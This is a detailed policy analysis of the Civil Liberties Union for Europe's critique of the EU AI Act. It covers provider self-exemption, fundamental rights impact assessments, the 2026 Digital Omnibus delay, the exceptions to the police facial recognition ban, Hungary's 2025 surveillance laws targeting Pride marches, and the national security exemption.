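# The Civil Liberties Union for Europe's assessment of the final EU AI Act

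## What Liberties asked for and what the final text gave it

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) is a Berlin-based network that campaigns to strengthen the rule of law in the European Union. From 2021 it pressed for stronger safeguards in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, together with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the European Civic Forum (ECF). In April 2024 the three organisations published a joint assessment, *Packed with Loopholes* (Day, Iwańska et al., 2024), which concluded that the Act fails to protect the rule of law and civic space, meaning the conditions that let people associate, assemble, protest and speak on public matters. They were most worried about public authorities, which by their account had already used AI to surveil activists, assess whether airline passengers posed a terrorism risk and assign judges to court cases.

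The EU AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but must meet the Act's strictest requirements. Most are high-risk because their use appears in Annex III, which lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The others are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Chatbots and deepfakes carry lighter disclosure duties, and most other software carries almost none. The duties for high-risk systems fall on both the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a police force or bank, who uses it.

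### From proposal to law

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022 and the European Parliament followed in June 2023, according to Radel-Cormann (2024) in *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*. The three institutions then negotiated the final text in closed talks known as a trilogue. The last round ended in a political deal on 8 December 2023. It took 37 hours, according to *The European AI Act is here!* by the responsible commissioner, Breton (2023).

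Officials still had to draft the details of the deal's legal text in technical meetings through December and January, so civil society groups based their first reactions on press releases and media reports. ECNL complained in *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) that the Council Presidency had pushed Parliament into far-reaching concessions on national security and policing after a night without sleep. In European Civic Forum's *After the trilogues, the EU AI Act falls short of needed guarantees* (2023), Kerttu Willamo called the Commission's proposal flawed from the start, "driven by market concerns rather than peoples' rights". The European AI Fund's collection of reactions, *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, includes none from Liberties, whose fullest judgement of the law is the April 2024 paper.

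The European Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, as it reported in *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. Most of the rest was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date lawmakers postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III.

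### The three demands of September 2023

While the trilogue was under way, Liberties, ECF and ECNL drafted and coordinated an open letter to the negotiators. More than 60 organisations signed it, among them Access Now, European Digital Rights and Amnesty International, which published the text as *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*. The signatories made three demands:

- Every high-risk system should undergo a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), an assessment before use of how the system may affect people's rights. The process should be open and the findings public.
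- Lawmakers should reject the Council's amendment excluding AI for national security from the Act.
- Lawmakers should return to the Commission's original Article 6(2), under which every use listed in Annex III was high-risk, and so remove the option for providers to exempt their own systems.

Liberties campaigned for the same points under its own name. In the Euronews article *To protect our rights, the EU AI Act must include rule of law safeguards*, Simon and Day argued that the debate had dealt at length with human rights but hardly at all with the rule of law, by which they meant things like independent courts, checks on power and equality before the law. They wanted impact assessments to cover both. In the press release on the letter, *Civil Society Calls on EU Legislators to Ensure the AI Act Protects...*, Orsolya Reich of Liberties gave as a reason that a growing number of countries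 use automated decision-making to relieve time pressure on judges, which bears on judicial independence and the right to a fair trial.

The final text gave the signatories little of what they asked for. It requires fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs), and Day and colleagues take credit for convincing the institutions to include them, but only some deployers must carry them out and the public sees little of the results. The signatories failed to prevent a national security exemption, and Article 2(3) excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. They also failed to remove self-exemption, which lets providers decide that their own systems are not high-risk, though the final text sets conditions for it.

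### The verdict of April 2024

Jonathan Day and Eva Simon of Liberties wrote the April 2024 paper with Karolina Iwańska of ECNL and Kerttu Willamo of ECF. They accept that the Act holds developers to high technical standards, for instance on documentation and data quality. Their complaint is that the measures meant to protect rights are full of exceptions, above all for law enforcement and migration, and that lawmakers put industry, security services and the police first. They also think the negotiators finished in a rush and left too much for the Commission to settle later through guidelines and secondary legislation. Day and colleagues group their objections under five flaws:

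1. Gaps and exceptions, such as those that let police use live facial recognition, could turn the prohibitions into "empty declarations".
2. Companies assess for themselves whether their systems are risky.
3. The standards for FRIAs are weak.
4. The use of AI for national security will be a "rights-free zone".
5. Nobody guarantees civil society a part in implementing and enforcing the Act.

### How self-exemption works

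Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the Annex III areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A provider can rely on this if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
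- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a draft.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling here means any automated processing of personal data that evaluates things like a person's work performance, finances, health or behaviour. A program that only puts job applicants' CVs into a uniform format could therefore qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks applicants by their likely performance could not.

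A provider who claims the exemption must document the assessment before the system goes on the market and show it to national authorities on request. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, which is open to the public except for the section on policing, migration and border control. If a market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) has sufficient reason to think the provider misclassified the system, it must evaluate the system and can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. A provider who misclassified a system to avoid those rules faces a fine.

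The provider's choice also determines the deployer's duties. Suppose a city buys a tool for handling benefit claims and the vendor has exempted it. The city then has no duty under the Act to assign trained staff to oversee the tool, tell claimants about it, register its use or carry out a FRIA. In its own article on the open letter, also called *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, Liberties wrote that public authorities would "arbitrarily escape all AI Act obligations". This is slightly overstated, because the prohibitions and disclosure rules apply whatever the risk class, and a city that repurposed the tool for a high-risk use would itself take on a provider's duties. But the safeguards that matter most to a claimant depend on the judgement of a vendor with a commercial interest in the outcome.

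Day and colleagues write in the April 2024 paper that providers decide "unilaterally". This is true of the procedure, because nobody has to approve the provider's assessment before the system goes on sale. But the word overstates the provider's freedom, and they mention neither the profiling exception nor the duties to document and register. The profiling exception prevents providers from exempting many of the systems that worry Day and colleagues, such as those that score individual visa applicants or benefit claimants. Their example is a provider who describes a system as merely preparatory although it could influence decisions about people. On a natural reading of Article 6(3), a system that materially influences decisions does not qualify for exemption, but the drafting is loose enough for a provider to argue that meeting one of the four conditions is sufficient.

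The objection is strongest on enforcement. Day and colleagues doubted that the new authorities would have the money and staff to check systems that their providers had declared exempt, and two years later the EU's lawmakers acknowledged that member states had been late in setting up those authorities. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, a 2025 report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) based on interviews with AI developers, sellers and users, also warned that the Act's broad definition of high-risk AI could introduce loopholes.

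### What a fundamental rights impact assessment requires

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure is exempt. This is much less than the open letter demanded. A private company that screens job applicants with AI uses a high-risk system but in most cases does not have to make a FRIA. The April 2024 paper does not list this gap among its objections.

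Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often;
- the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they risk;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- the measures it will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and ways to complain.

The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results, using a template that the Commission's AI Office has to draw up.

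Day and colleagues object first that this only requires deployers to list the risks and say what they will do once harm occurs. Deployers have no clear obligation to decide whether the impact is acceptable or to prevent it where they can. Other parts of the Act partly address this objection. Providers must reduce the risks of a high-risk system until what remains is acceptable, and a deployer with reason to think that a system endangers people's rights must suspend it. But Liberties wanted deployers such as police forces and welfare offices to ask beforehand whether they should use a system at all, and neither rule requires that.

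Public authorities also do not have to consider how a system might affect the rule of law. Day and colleagues present this as a departure from the open letter, but the letter's three closing demands do not mention a rule-of-law test. The test appears in Liberties' article about the letter and in the Euronews piece.

Another objection is that the negotiators removed a requirement to consult outside groups, including civil society and the people a system affects. The final text mentions only in a recital, a non-binding passage in the preamble, that deployers could involve such groups where appropriate. Legal scholars have questioned the model on other grounds too, with Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) arguing in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that AI can affect rights beyond the 23 that the Act identifies.

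The paper notes that deployers must in principle publish a summary of their assessment's results, but that police and migration authorities need not. The exception is wider than that and also covers, for example, a bank that assesses its credit-scoring system, because only public authorities have to enter a summary in the database.

### Complaints and participation

People who believe someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Day and colleagues object that the authority does not have to respond and need only take complaints into account in its investigations. Article 85 does require authorities to handle complaints under dedicated procedures, but it does not give the complainant a right to a decision. Day and colleagues conflate this with the right to information about high-risk systems, which is stronger than they suggest. If a deployer uses a high-risk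 system to help make a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 lets that person demand an explanation directly from the deployer. This right does not apply if the provider has exempted the system from the high-risk category.

According to the paper, civil society groups can act on behalf of others only where consumer rights are at stake. They could represent people harmed by credit scoring, but not protesters whom the police had put under biometric surveillance. This is because lawmakers added the Act to the list of laws covered by the EU's directive on collective consumer actions but created no equivalent for civil liberties. Article 85 reduces the effect somewhat by allowing any natural or legal person to complain. Liberties could report unlawful surveillance of a protest in its own name, though it could not seek redress for the protesters.

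According to Day and colleagues, civil society's only formal way to take part in implementing the Act is through membership of the advisory forum, which advises the Commission and the national authorities. The Act requires equal weight for commercial and non-commercial interests in the forum and gives the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights a permanent seat. Day and colleagues urged the Commission to ensure that the forum has enough expertise on fundamental rights. They attribute the weakness of these provisions to the legislative process, in which they say business lobbyists and security services had great influence while rights groups had little access to the Council or the trilogue. They propose a binding framework for dialogue between the EU institutions and civil society.

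### The July 2025 submission and the Digital Omnibus

Liberties next tried to fix some of this through the Commission's guidance. In a submission of 18 July 2025 on the classification of high-risk systems, Liberties (2025) asked for a FRIA template that goes beyond a checklist and makes deployers justify using the system as necessary and proportionate. It wanted deployers to publish the assessment, give reasons for anything they withhold, and record how they tried to involve affected groups and whose views are missing. It also wanted them to keep the FRIA separate from the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires, arguing that a FRIA covers the full range of rights and not just those connected with personal data.

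On the high-risk rules, Liberties also wanted the Commission to treat replacing a system's underlying language model as a "substantial modification", which would trigger a new compliance check. It proposed extending Annex III to cover identifying people at close range by comparing their biometric data with a database. It asked for guidance on systems already in use, saying that their exemption undermined fundamental rights. The submission does not address the conditions for self-exemption, although Day and colleagues had promised to use the guidelines to narrow that loophole.

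Four months later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. Parliament and Council fast-tracked the part on AI. The result was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Those rules, including the duty to make a FRIA, now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

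Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The sixteen-month delay therefore extends the exemption to new Annex III systems that reach the market during that period. The Omnibus also makes clear that if one unit is sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are exempt too.

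The final text keeps registration for self-exempted systems, a better outcome than Liberties might have feared, since the Commission had wanted to abolish it. *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch's summary of a joint analysis by nine organisations including ECNL, counts that plan among the Commission's worst proposals. Providers will no longer have to enter a short summary of why they consider a system not to be high-risk, or list the member states where it is available. Outsiders will still be able to see which of the four conditions a provider relies on but not the reasoning, although authorities can ask for the full assessment.

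The lawmakers moved away from what Liberties had requested on fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs). Deployers may now copy relevant parts of their data protection assessment into the FRIA or refer to them. Liberties had also asked that public bodies responsible for fundamental rights have full access to the records. Under the amended Article 77, these bodies must send their requests through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

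Liberties signed a joint civil society letter against the Omnibus. Raposo (2026) criticizes the Omnibus from the opposite direction in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time. The law firm White & Case likewise told its clients, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, that the later deadlines do not materially reduce the work they must do.

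## Live facial recognition by police: the ban and its exceptions

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Day and colleagues begin their list of flaws with this ban because they think the exceptions defeat its purpose. Parliament voted for a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance in June 2023 but gave it up in the December deal, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*.

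### What the ban covers

The Act calls the technology remote biometric identification (RBI), which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database. One example is a ceiling camera in a metro station that compares passengers with a list of suspects. An airport gate that checks a traveller's face against their passport does not count, because the traveller takes part and the gate only confirms that they are who they claim to be. Under the non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, a police body camera with facial recognition counts as "remote" if an officer films a whole demonstration with it.

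The ban applies when the police, or someone acting on their behalf, use remote biometric identification (RBI) in real time, in a publicly accessible place and for law enforcement. Stadiums and concert halls are publicly accessible even if visitors need a ticket, but websites are not. Companies may still sell live RBI systems. A bank that uses one on its own initiative to catch fraudsters also falls outside the ban, although the Act treats the system as high-risk and data protection law applies.

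### The three exceptions

The police may use live RBI where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- **Victims and missing people.** They may search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing persons.
- **Threats.** They may try to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable.
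- **Suspects.** They may locate or identify a person suspected of one of 16 kinds of crime listed in Annex II, including murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and sabotage. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The European Commission illustrates the limits with the example of a city festival. Police may not compare everyone who walks in with a watchlist in the hope of catching wanted criminals. They may be able to use live RBI if they have a photograph of a particular man wanted for drug trafficking under a European Arrest Warrant and reason to believe he will be there. They may never use it to find a shoplifter.

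### The conditions for using an exception

The exceptions do not authorise anything by themselves. Articles 5(2) to 5(7) require the following:

1. **A national law.** A member state that wants its police to use live RBI must pass a law specifying the permitted purposes and crimes, and notify the Commission within 30 days. It can allow less than the Act does, or nothing. Without such a law, live use has been illegal since 2 February 2025.
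2. **An impact assessment and registration.** The police must complete a FRIA and register the system in the non-public section of the EU database. The Commission expects them to make the assessment even before the general rules on FRIAs apply.
3. **Authorisation of each use.** A court or an independent administrative authority must find that the use is necessary and proportionate, and limited to the strictly necessary time, area and people.
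4. **A specific target.** The police may use the system only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects for someone on the basis of a match alone.
5. **Notification.** The police must report each use to the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority. These send annual reports to the Commission, which publishes aggregate figures.

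In an emergency, the police can switch the system on before they have authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. They can also register the system late, but they cannot postpone the fundamental rights impact assessment.

The police do not always need to know their target's name. The Commission accepts that police with concrete information about an attack planned by a terrorist group could compare a crowd with a database of the group's members to find the attacker.

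### Looser rules for recorded footage

If the police run the comparison later, on recorded footage, the Act calls it "post" RBI and allows it as a high-risk use. Article 26(10) sets conditions for searches for suspects and convicted offenders, which are considerably weaker than those for live use:

| | Real-time RBI | Post RBI |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | 16 listed kinds of crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
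| National law required by the Act | Yes | No |
| Who authorises | A court or independent administrative authority | A court, or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review |
| Request after use begins | Only in an emergency, within 24 hours | In any case, within 48 hours |
| Rules apply from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

Police need no authorisation to use post RBI for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect, provided they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. They could therefore identify a shoplifter filmed by a security camera without asking a judge. But Article 26(10) forbids untargeted use with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a missing person. Member states may also adopt stricter rules.

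When Parliament presented the December 2023 deal, it said police would use post RBI only to search for people suspected or convicted of a serious crime. The word "serious" was dropped during the technical drafting that followed, which made the rule broader than the one announced.

### Do the exceptions defeat the ban?

Day and colleagues argue that the exceptions could allow authorities to identify, harass or arrest people at protests. Under Recital 33 of the Act, however, live RBI is justified only in narrowly defined situations where a substantial public interest outweighs the risk to people's rights. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, largely accepts this. Its *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the overlapping conditions "a feature, not a bug", because they leave very little room for lawful use and involve authorities other than the police.

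A police force that followed the conditions could not scan a demonstration to find out who was there, because attending a demonstration is not a listed crime and the search needs a specific target. But to find one suspect in a crowd, the system has to process the face of everyone who passes the camera. The Commission warns that people who know they are being monitored may change their behaviour or stay away.

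The list of crimes also leaves governments some discretion, because national law defines the offences. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to make practice diverge between countries. For example, a government could classify damage to a pipeline by climate activists as sabotage, with a maximum sentence of four years. If it had also passed the necessary law, its police could ask a court for permission to look for a suspect at the next climate march. The court would still have to find the search necessary and proportionate, so the outcome would depend heavily on the court's independence.

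Day and colleagues wrongly write that police could use live systems in urgent cases without a FRIA. In such cases, Article 5(2) waives only prior registration and Article 5(3) waives only prior authorisation. Day and colleagues' concern about urgency is still reasonable. The police have 24 hours to request authorisation, so a three-hour march may be over before they do. If a judge then refuses the request, deleting the data does not help someone who went home when the cameras appeared. The FRIA is not a substitute for the judge's decision, because the police make it in general terms before they first put the system into service.

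They also fear that governments will use the Act to legitimise uses of facial recognition that data protection authorities had stopped. Article 5 gives the police no new powers, and the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for policing, still allows them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. But the main obstacle has sometimes been the lack of a national law. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority objected to SARI Real Time, a live system planned by the interior ministry, because no law provided a sufficient basis for it. A government in that position could now pass a law modelled on Article 5 and present it as compliant with EU standards. It is less clear how much protection people would lose, since the Future of Privacy Forum says that data protection enforcement against live police systems was limited before the Act.

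### Hungary's amendments of March 2025

The first real test of the ban came from Hungarian legislation that did not use the exceptions. On 18 March 2025, Hungary's parliament, in which Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party had a majority, amended three laws within 24 hours and without public consultation. The amendments took effect on 15 April. The amended assembly law required the police to ban gatherings that promote or display homosexuality or gender reassignment, which in effect outlawed Pride marches. Attending a banned gathering was an infraction, a minor offence punishable by a fine.

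Liberties' *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* explains that, before the third amendment, Hungarian police could use facial recognition only for infractions punishable by detention. The amendment allowed them to use it for every infraction, including jaywalking.

Liberties, ECNL, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union published a joint legal analysis of the amendments, *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the system works. The police submit a still image to a system run by the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. The system converts the face into a biometric template and compares it with a state register built from photographs in identity cards, passports and driving licences, as well as criminal and asylum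 records. It returns codes for the five closest matches, and the police decide which may be the suspect. The register presumably includes most Hungarian adults, very few of whom are suspected of an offence.

Simon and colleagues inferred from the legislation that the police can connect directly to the institute's system during a demonstration, and that the images come from video that officers routinely record at assemblies. They filed a freedom of information request to confirm this and asked the Commission's AI Office to put questions to the Hungarian authorities. In June 2025, Liberties' *Facial Recognition to Target Pride in Hungary* described the official replies to such requests as "evasive and incomplete".

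### Is the Hungarian system "real-time"?

The legal case depends mainly on whether the system counts as real-time, because the ban does not cover post RBI. Article 3(42) defines real-time RBI as capturing, comparing and identifying without significant delay, and includes "limited short delays" so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting briefly. Under Recital 17, real-time systems use live or "near-live" material, whereas post systems use material generated before the system is used on the people concerned. Simon and colleagues argue that an officer who can film a protester and get a match within moments is using near-live material, even if the system analyses single frames.

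They also rely on paragraph 310 of the Commission's guidelines. In their summary, a use is real-time unless the person has probably already left the scene. The paragraph supports them less than this summary suggests, because the Commission counts a delay as significant "at least" once the person has probably moved on from "the place" where the camera filmed them, and expects authorities to judge other delays case by case. This leaves open whether a shorter delay can also be significant. It is also unclear what "the place" means at a march, where people filmed by an officer leave the spot within a minute but may stay on the route all afternoon.

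Paragraph 312 of the guidelines supports them better. There the Commission considers an officer who covertly photographs someone with a phone and immediately searches a database for the face, and concludes that this may fall under the ban, depending on the circumstances. So the Hungarian system's use of still images does not in itself exempt it from the ban. If police used it during a march as Simon and colleagues describe, the ban very probably applied. If they took the footage back to the station and searched it the next day, they were using post RBI. The Hungarian law appears to permit both uses.

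For now the Act would do little about retrospective facial recognition. Liberties noted in 2025 that the rules for it would take effect in 2026, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed them to December 2027. Because the Hungarian system was already in service, its operators may have until August 2030 to comply.

### Infractions and the exceptions

Hungary could also argue that infractions are not crimes, so the police were not using the system for law enforcement as the Act defines it. Simon and colleagues reply that Hungary's own data protection law places infraction procedures under the Law Enforcement Directive. They add that, under EU Court of Justice case law, an offence can count as criminal because of its nature and penalty, whatever a country calls it. Otherwise, any government could escape the ban by relabelling offences.

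This is convincing for banned protests, where the state punishes people for taking part and the police are present to keep order. It is a little weaker for jaywalking, because the Commission gives petty traffic offences as an example of administrative offences that fall outside the separate predictive policing prohibition in Article 5.

None of the exceptions allows Hungary to use real-time facial recognition at a banned Pride march. The marchers are not missing and pose no imminent threat to life, and attending a banned assembly is neither on the list of crimes nor punishable by four years in prison. The government said it wanted to protect children, which is not one of the permitted purposes. Hungary is therefore poor evidence that the exceptions are too broad. If Parliament had won its full ban on real-time remote biometric identification, the same dispute over the meaning of "real-time"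 would have followed.

The argument from fundamental rights does not depend on how quickly the police obtain a match. Simon and colleagues cite *Glukhin v. Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated the privacy of a peaceful protester by using facial recognition to identify and arrest him. They argue that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives Hungarians at least the same protection.

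### The Pride marches and the appeals to the Commission

Shortly before Budapest Pride, Liberties and its partners sent the Commission an open letter with more than 40 signatories. They asked it to open an infringement procedure, through which the Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law. They also asked it to seek interim measures in the case it already had against Hungary's 2021 child protection law, on which the Pride ban was based.

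Budapest Pride took place on 28 June 2025 after the city government made it a municipal event. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* puts the turnout at a record 200,000 to 300,000, so the threat of facial recognition did not keep the crowds away, though it may have deterred people with more to lose.

The organisers of Pécs Pride, planned for 4 October, did not have the same protection. The police banned their march, and the Kúria, Hungary's highest court, upheld the ban. Balázs Dénes, the executive director of Liberties, wrote to the Commission again on 29 September together with the three partner organisations. He called Pécs the first event to fall fully within the scope of the new laws and repeated the demand for an infringement procedure, this time also requesting interim measures against those laws (Dénes, 2025, *Civil Society Calls on Commission to Act*).

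According to ECNL, people saw facial recognition vans at both marches, and the authorities opened criminal proceedings against the organisers. The vans suggest that the police were prepared to identify people on the spot, but they do not establish whether officers ran any comparisons or how quickly, which a court would need to know. In 2026, a year after the amendments, ECNL wrote that the use of facial recognition in Hungary "remains unchallenged".

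This looks mainly like a failure of enforcement. The Act relies on national authorities to enforce the prohibitions, and each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. The rules on penalties took effect only on 2 August 2025, after Budapest Pride. When a government writes the offending practice into law, the Commission is better placed to act than that country's own regulator. The Act's drafting is also partly to blame. The vague boundary between real-time and post RBI makes an infringement case harder to prove, and the weak rules on post RBI give governments more reason to claim that their systems are retrospective.

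Péter Magyar replaced Viktor Orbán as Hungary's prime minister in May 2026, and on 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to reform the child protection law (Bayer, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*, 2026). The reform removed the ban on showing minors material that depicts or promotes sexual and gender diversity, according to Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026). Since the assembly law refers to the child protection law, the reform may also have removed the legal ground for banning Pride.

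The power to use facial recognition for every infraction comes from a separate law, and Meduza mentions no change to it. Rights advocates welcomed the reform but called for a review of other discriminatory provisions from the Orbán years. ECNL had already said it would press the new government to repeal the 2025 amendments and would support legal action if they stayed in force.

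## The exemption for national security

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes any system sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". An intelligence service that stays within this exemption can use AI that Article 5 otherwise bans, and the Act imposes no duties on it. Day and colleagues call the result a "rights-free zone".

### What "exclusively" means

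The exemption depends on what a system is used for, regardless of who uses it. It covers a private company that analyses faces for an intelligence service as well as the service itself. The police cannot claim it simply because their work concerns security. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm that the Act applies whenever police use AI to fight crime or protect public security, and that it covers the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

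The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* deals with systems that have more than one use:

- If someone uses a national security system for another purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. Whoever uses it must make sure it complies.
- If a company sells a system for both national security and policing, it must meet the Act's requirements from the start. An intelligence service can still use the system outside the Act.
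- If an intelligence service takes over a system sold for civilian or police work, its use for national security is exempt.

So the word "exclusively" limits vendors more than intelligence services. A company cannot avoid the Act by adding national security to its product's list of uses, but an intelligence service keeps its exemption even if police forces own the same product.

The Act does not define national security. The Commission relies on the EU Court of Justice, which describes it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for instance against terrorism. It does not include road safety or the running of the courts. The Court also distinguishes it from public security, which covers the general risk of disturbances, even serious ones. But a terrorist threat is also one of the grounds on which police may use live facial recognition under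 Article 5, so a government that fears an attack has some choice about which rules to follow.

### The same system at a railway station and a demonstration

Suppose a company builds a system for an intelligence service, which uses it in a railway station to compare live images of every passenger's face with a watchlist of suspected foreign agents. The Act does not apply, so the service needs no authorisation under Article 5, no fundamental rights impact assessment and no entry in the EU database. The Commission gives nearly the same example in its guidelines and treats it as exempt, even if a private operator does the work for the service.

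A month later the police borrow the system to look for a murder suspect at a demonstration. This is law enforcement, so the Act applies even if they return the system the same evening. They must check beforehand that the system complies, and they must meet all the conditions for live facial recognition, including that national law permits it.

It is less clear whether the exemption applies if the intelligence service runs the system at the demonstration itself. If the service is looking for a foreign agent planning to blow up a power station, the exemption probably applies. If the government only expects the march to turn violent, that is a matter of public security, and the service would be doing police work. The cameras scan the same faces in both cases, and the marchers cannot see which watchlist the system is using.

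Recital 24 also does not address cases in which the service keeps the system but passes a match to the police. If the police made an arrest based on that match, a court might conclude that the service had not used the system exclusively for national security.

### How the exemption reached the final text

The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only military AI, and the governments in the Council widened the exemption. In March 2022, ECNL (2022) criticised a compromise text from the Council's Slovenian Presidency, for example for not making clear whether the Act would cover systems that companies develop on their own initiative to sell to armed forces. The final text exempts such systems if the companies market them exclusively for military use.

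Investigate Europe, a cross-border team of journalists, obtained more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors. According to the minutes for 18 November 2022, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments, including those of Italy, Sweden, Finland and Hungary, backed France at a later meeting.

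In the last round of the trilogue, the negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose AI in the first 22 hours and spent the final day, 8 December 2023, on the prohibitions and national security. The news service Agence Europe reported that the Council seemed to have the upper hand that day. A source in Parliament later told Investigate Europe that "this battle was one of the toughest and we lost it".

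Day and colleagues write that the exemption "was introduced" in the last stages of the trilogue. Parliament gave way then, but the Council had been working on the exemption since at least early 2022, and in September 2023 Liberties had asked the negotiators to reject it. Day and colleagues' complaint about secrecy is fairer, because Investigate Europe published the minutes only days before the first bans took effect in February 2025, far too late for anyone to use them to influence the law.

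### Liberties' case against the exemption

Day and colleagues fear that governments will invoke national security to introduce systems that the Act otherwise bans, such as those for mass biometric surveillance. These systems would also be exempt from the Act's technical requirements, including those on data quality, so they could be badly made as well as intrusive.

They consider the danger greatest in countries where the rule of law is already weak. Before the deal, Simon and Day, in *To protect our rights*, cited Pegasus, spyware that governments had used against journalists, human rights activists and politicians. They added that national security can mean different things in different member states, which would leave people in some countries less protected than in others. The April 2024 paper instead names France and Hungary as countries where governments had already used national security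 to restrict the freedoms of association, assembly and expression and to expand police surveillance. For evidence, it links to criticism of France's "global security" bill and of Hungary's law on protecting national sovereignty.

These examples show that governments stretch the idea of national security, but they are weak evidence of what the AI Act would have changed. Pegasus, which breaks into phones and copies their contents, may not count as an AI system, and Article 5 does not ban it. The French bill and the Hungarian law predate the Act. When Hungary extended police facial recognition in 2025, its government cited child protection, so that case does not illustrate the exemption either.

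Day and colleagues' point about oversight is harder to answer. They see no clear way for anyone to verify that a use is justified, or for the people affected to challenge it. A service that relies on the exemption does not have to register its system, notify a regulator or state its purpose. A market surveillance authority would have to discover the system before it could dispute that purpose.

Liberties wants exceptions for national security to be decided case by case, applying the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Human rights treaties generally work this way. ECNL (2023) points out that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, lets states restrict rights for national security if the restriction has a clear legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. Under such a test, the service in the railway station would have to show why it needed to scan thousands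 of passengers to find a few foreign agents, which the AI Act does not require it to do.

### Do the EU treaties justify the exemption?

Day and colleagues also argue that such a broad exemption "is not justified under EU treaties" and contradicts the case law of the Court of Justice. The governments have a good reply in Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 gives this as a justification for the exemption.

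The Court, however, has held that Article 4(2) does not exempt a national measure from EU law merely because its purpose is national security. It ruled this way in two cases on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned British rules that made telecoms companies hand over bulk data about their customers' communications to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that made them store such data. EU privacy law applied in both cases because the states had imposed duties on private companies.

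The Court did not rule out such measures altogether. In *La Quadrature du Net* it allowed states to order general data retention for a limited time if they faced a serious and genuine threat to national security, provided that a court or independent body could review the order. It set similar conditions for automated analysis of everyone's communications data. This approach is close to the case-by-case test that Liberties wants.

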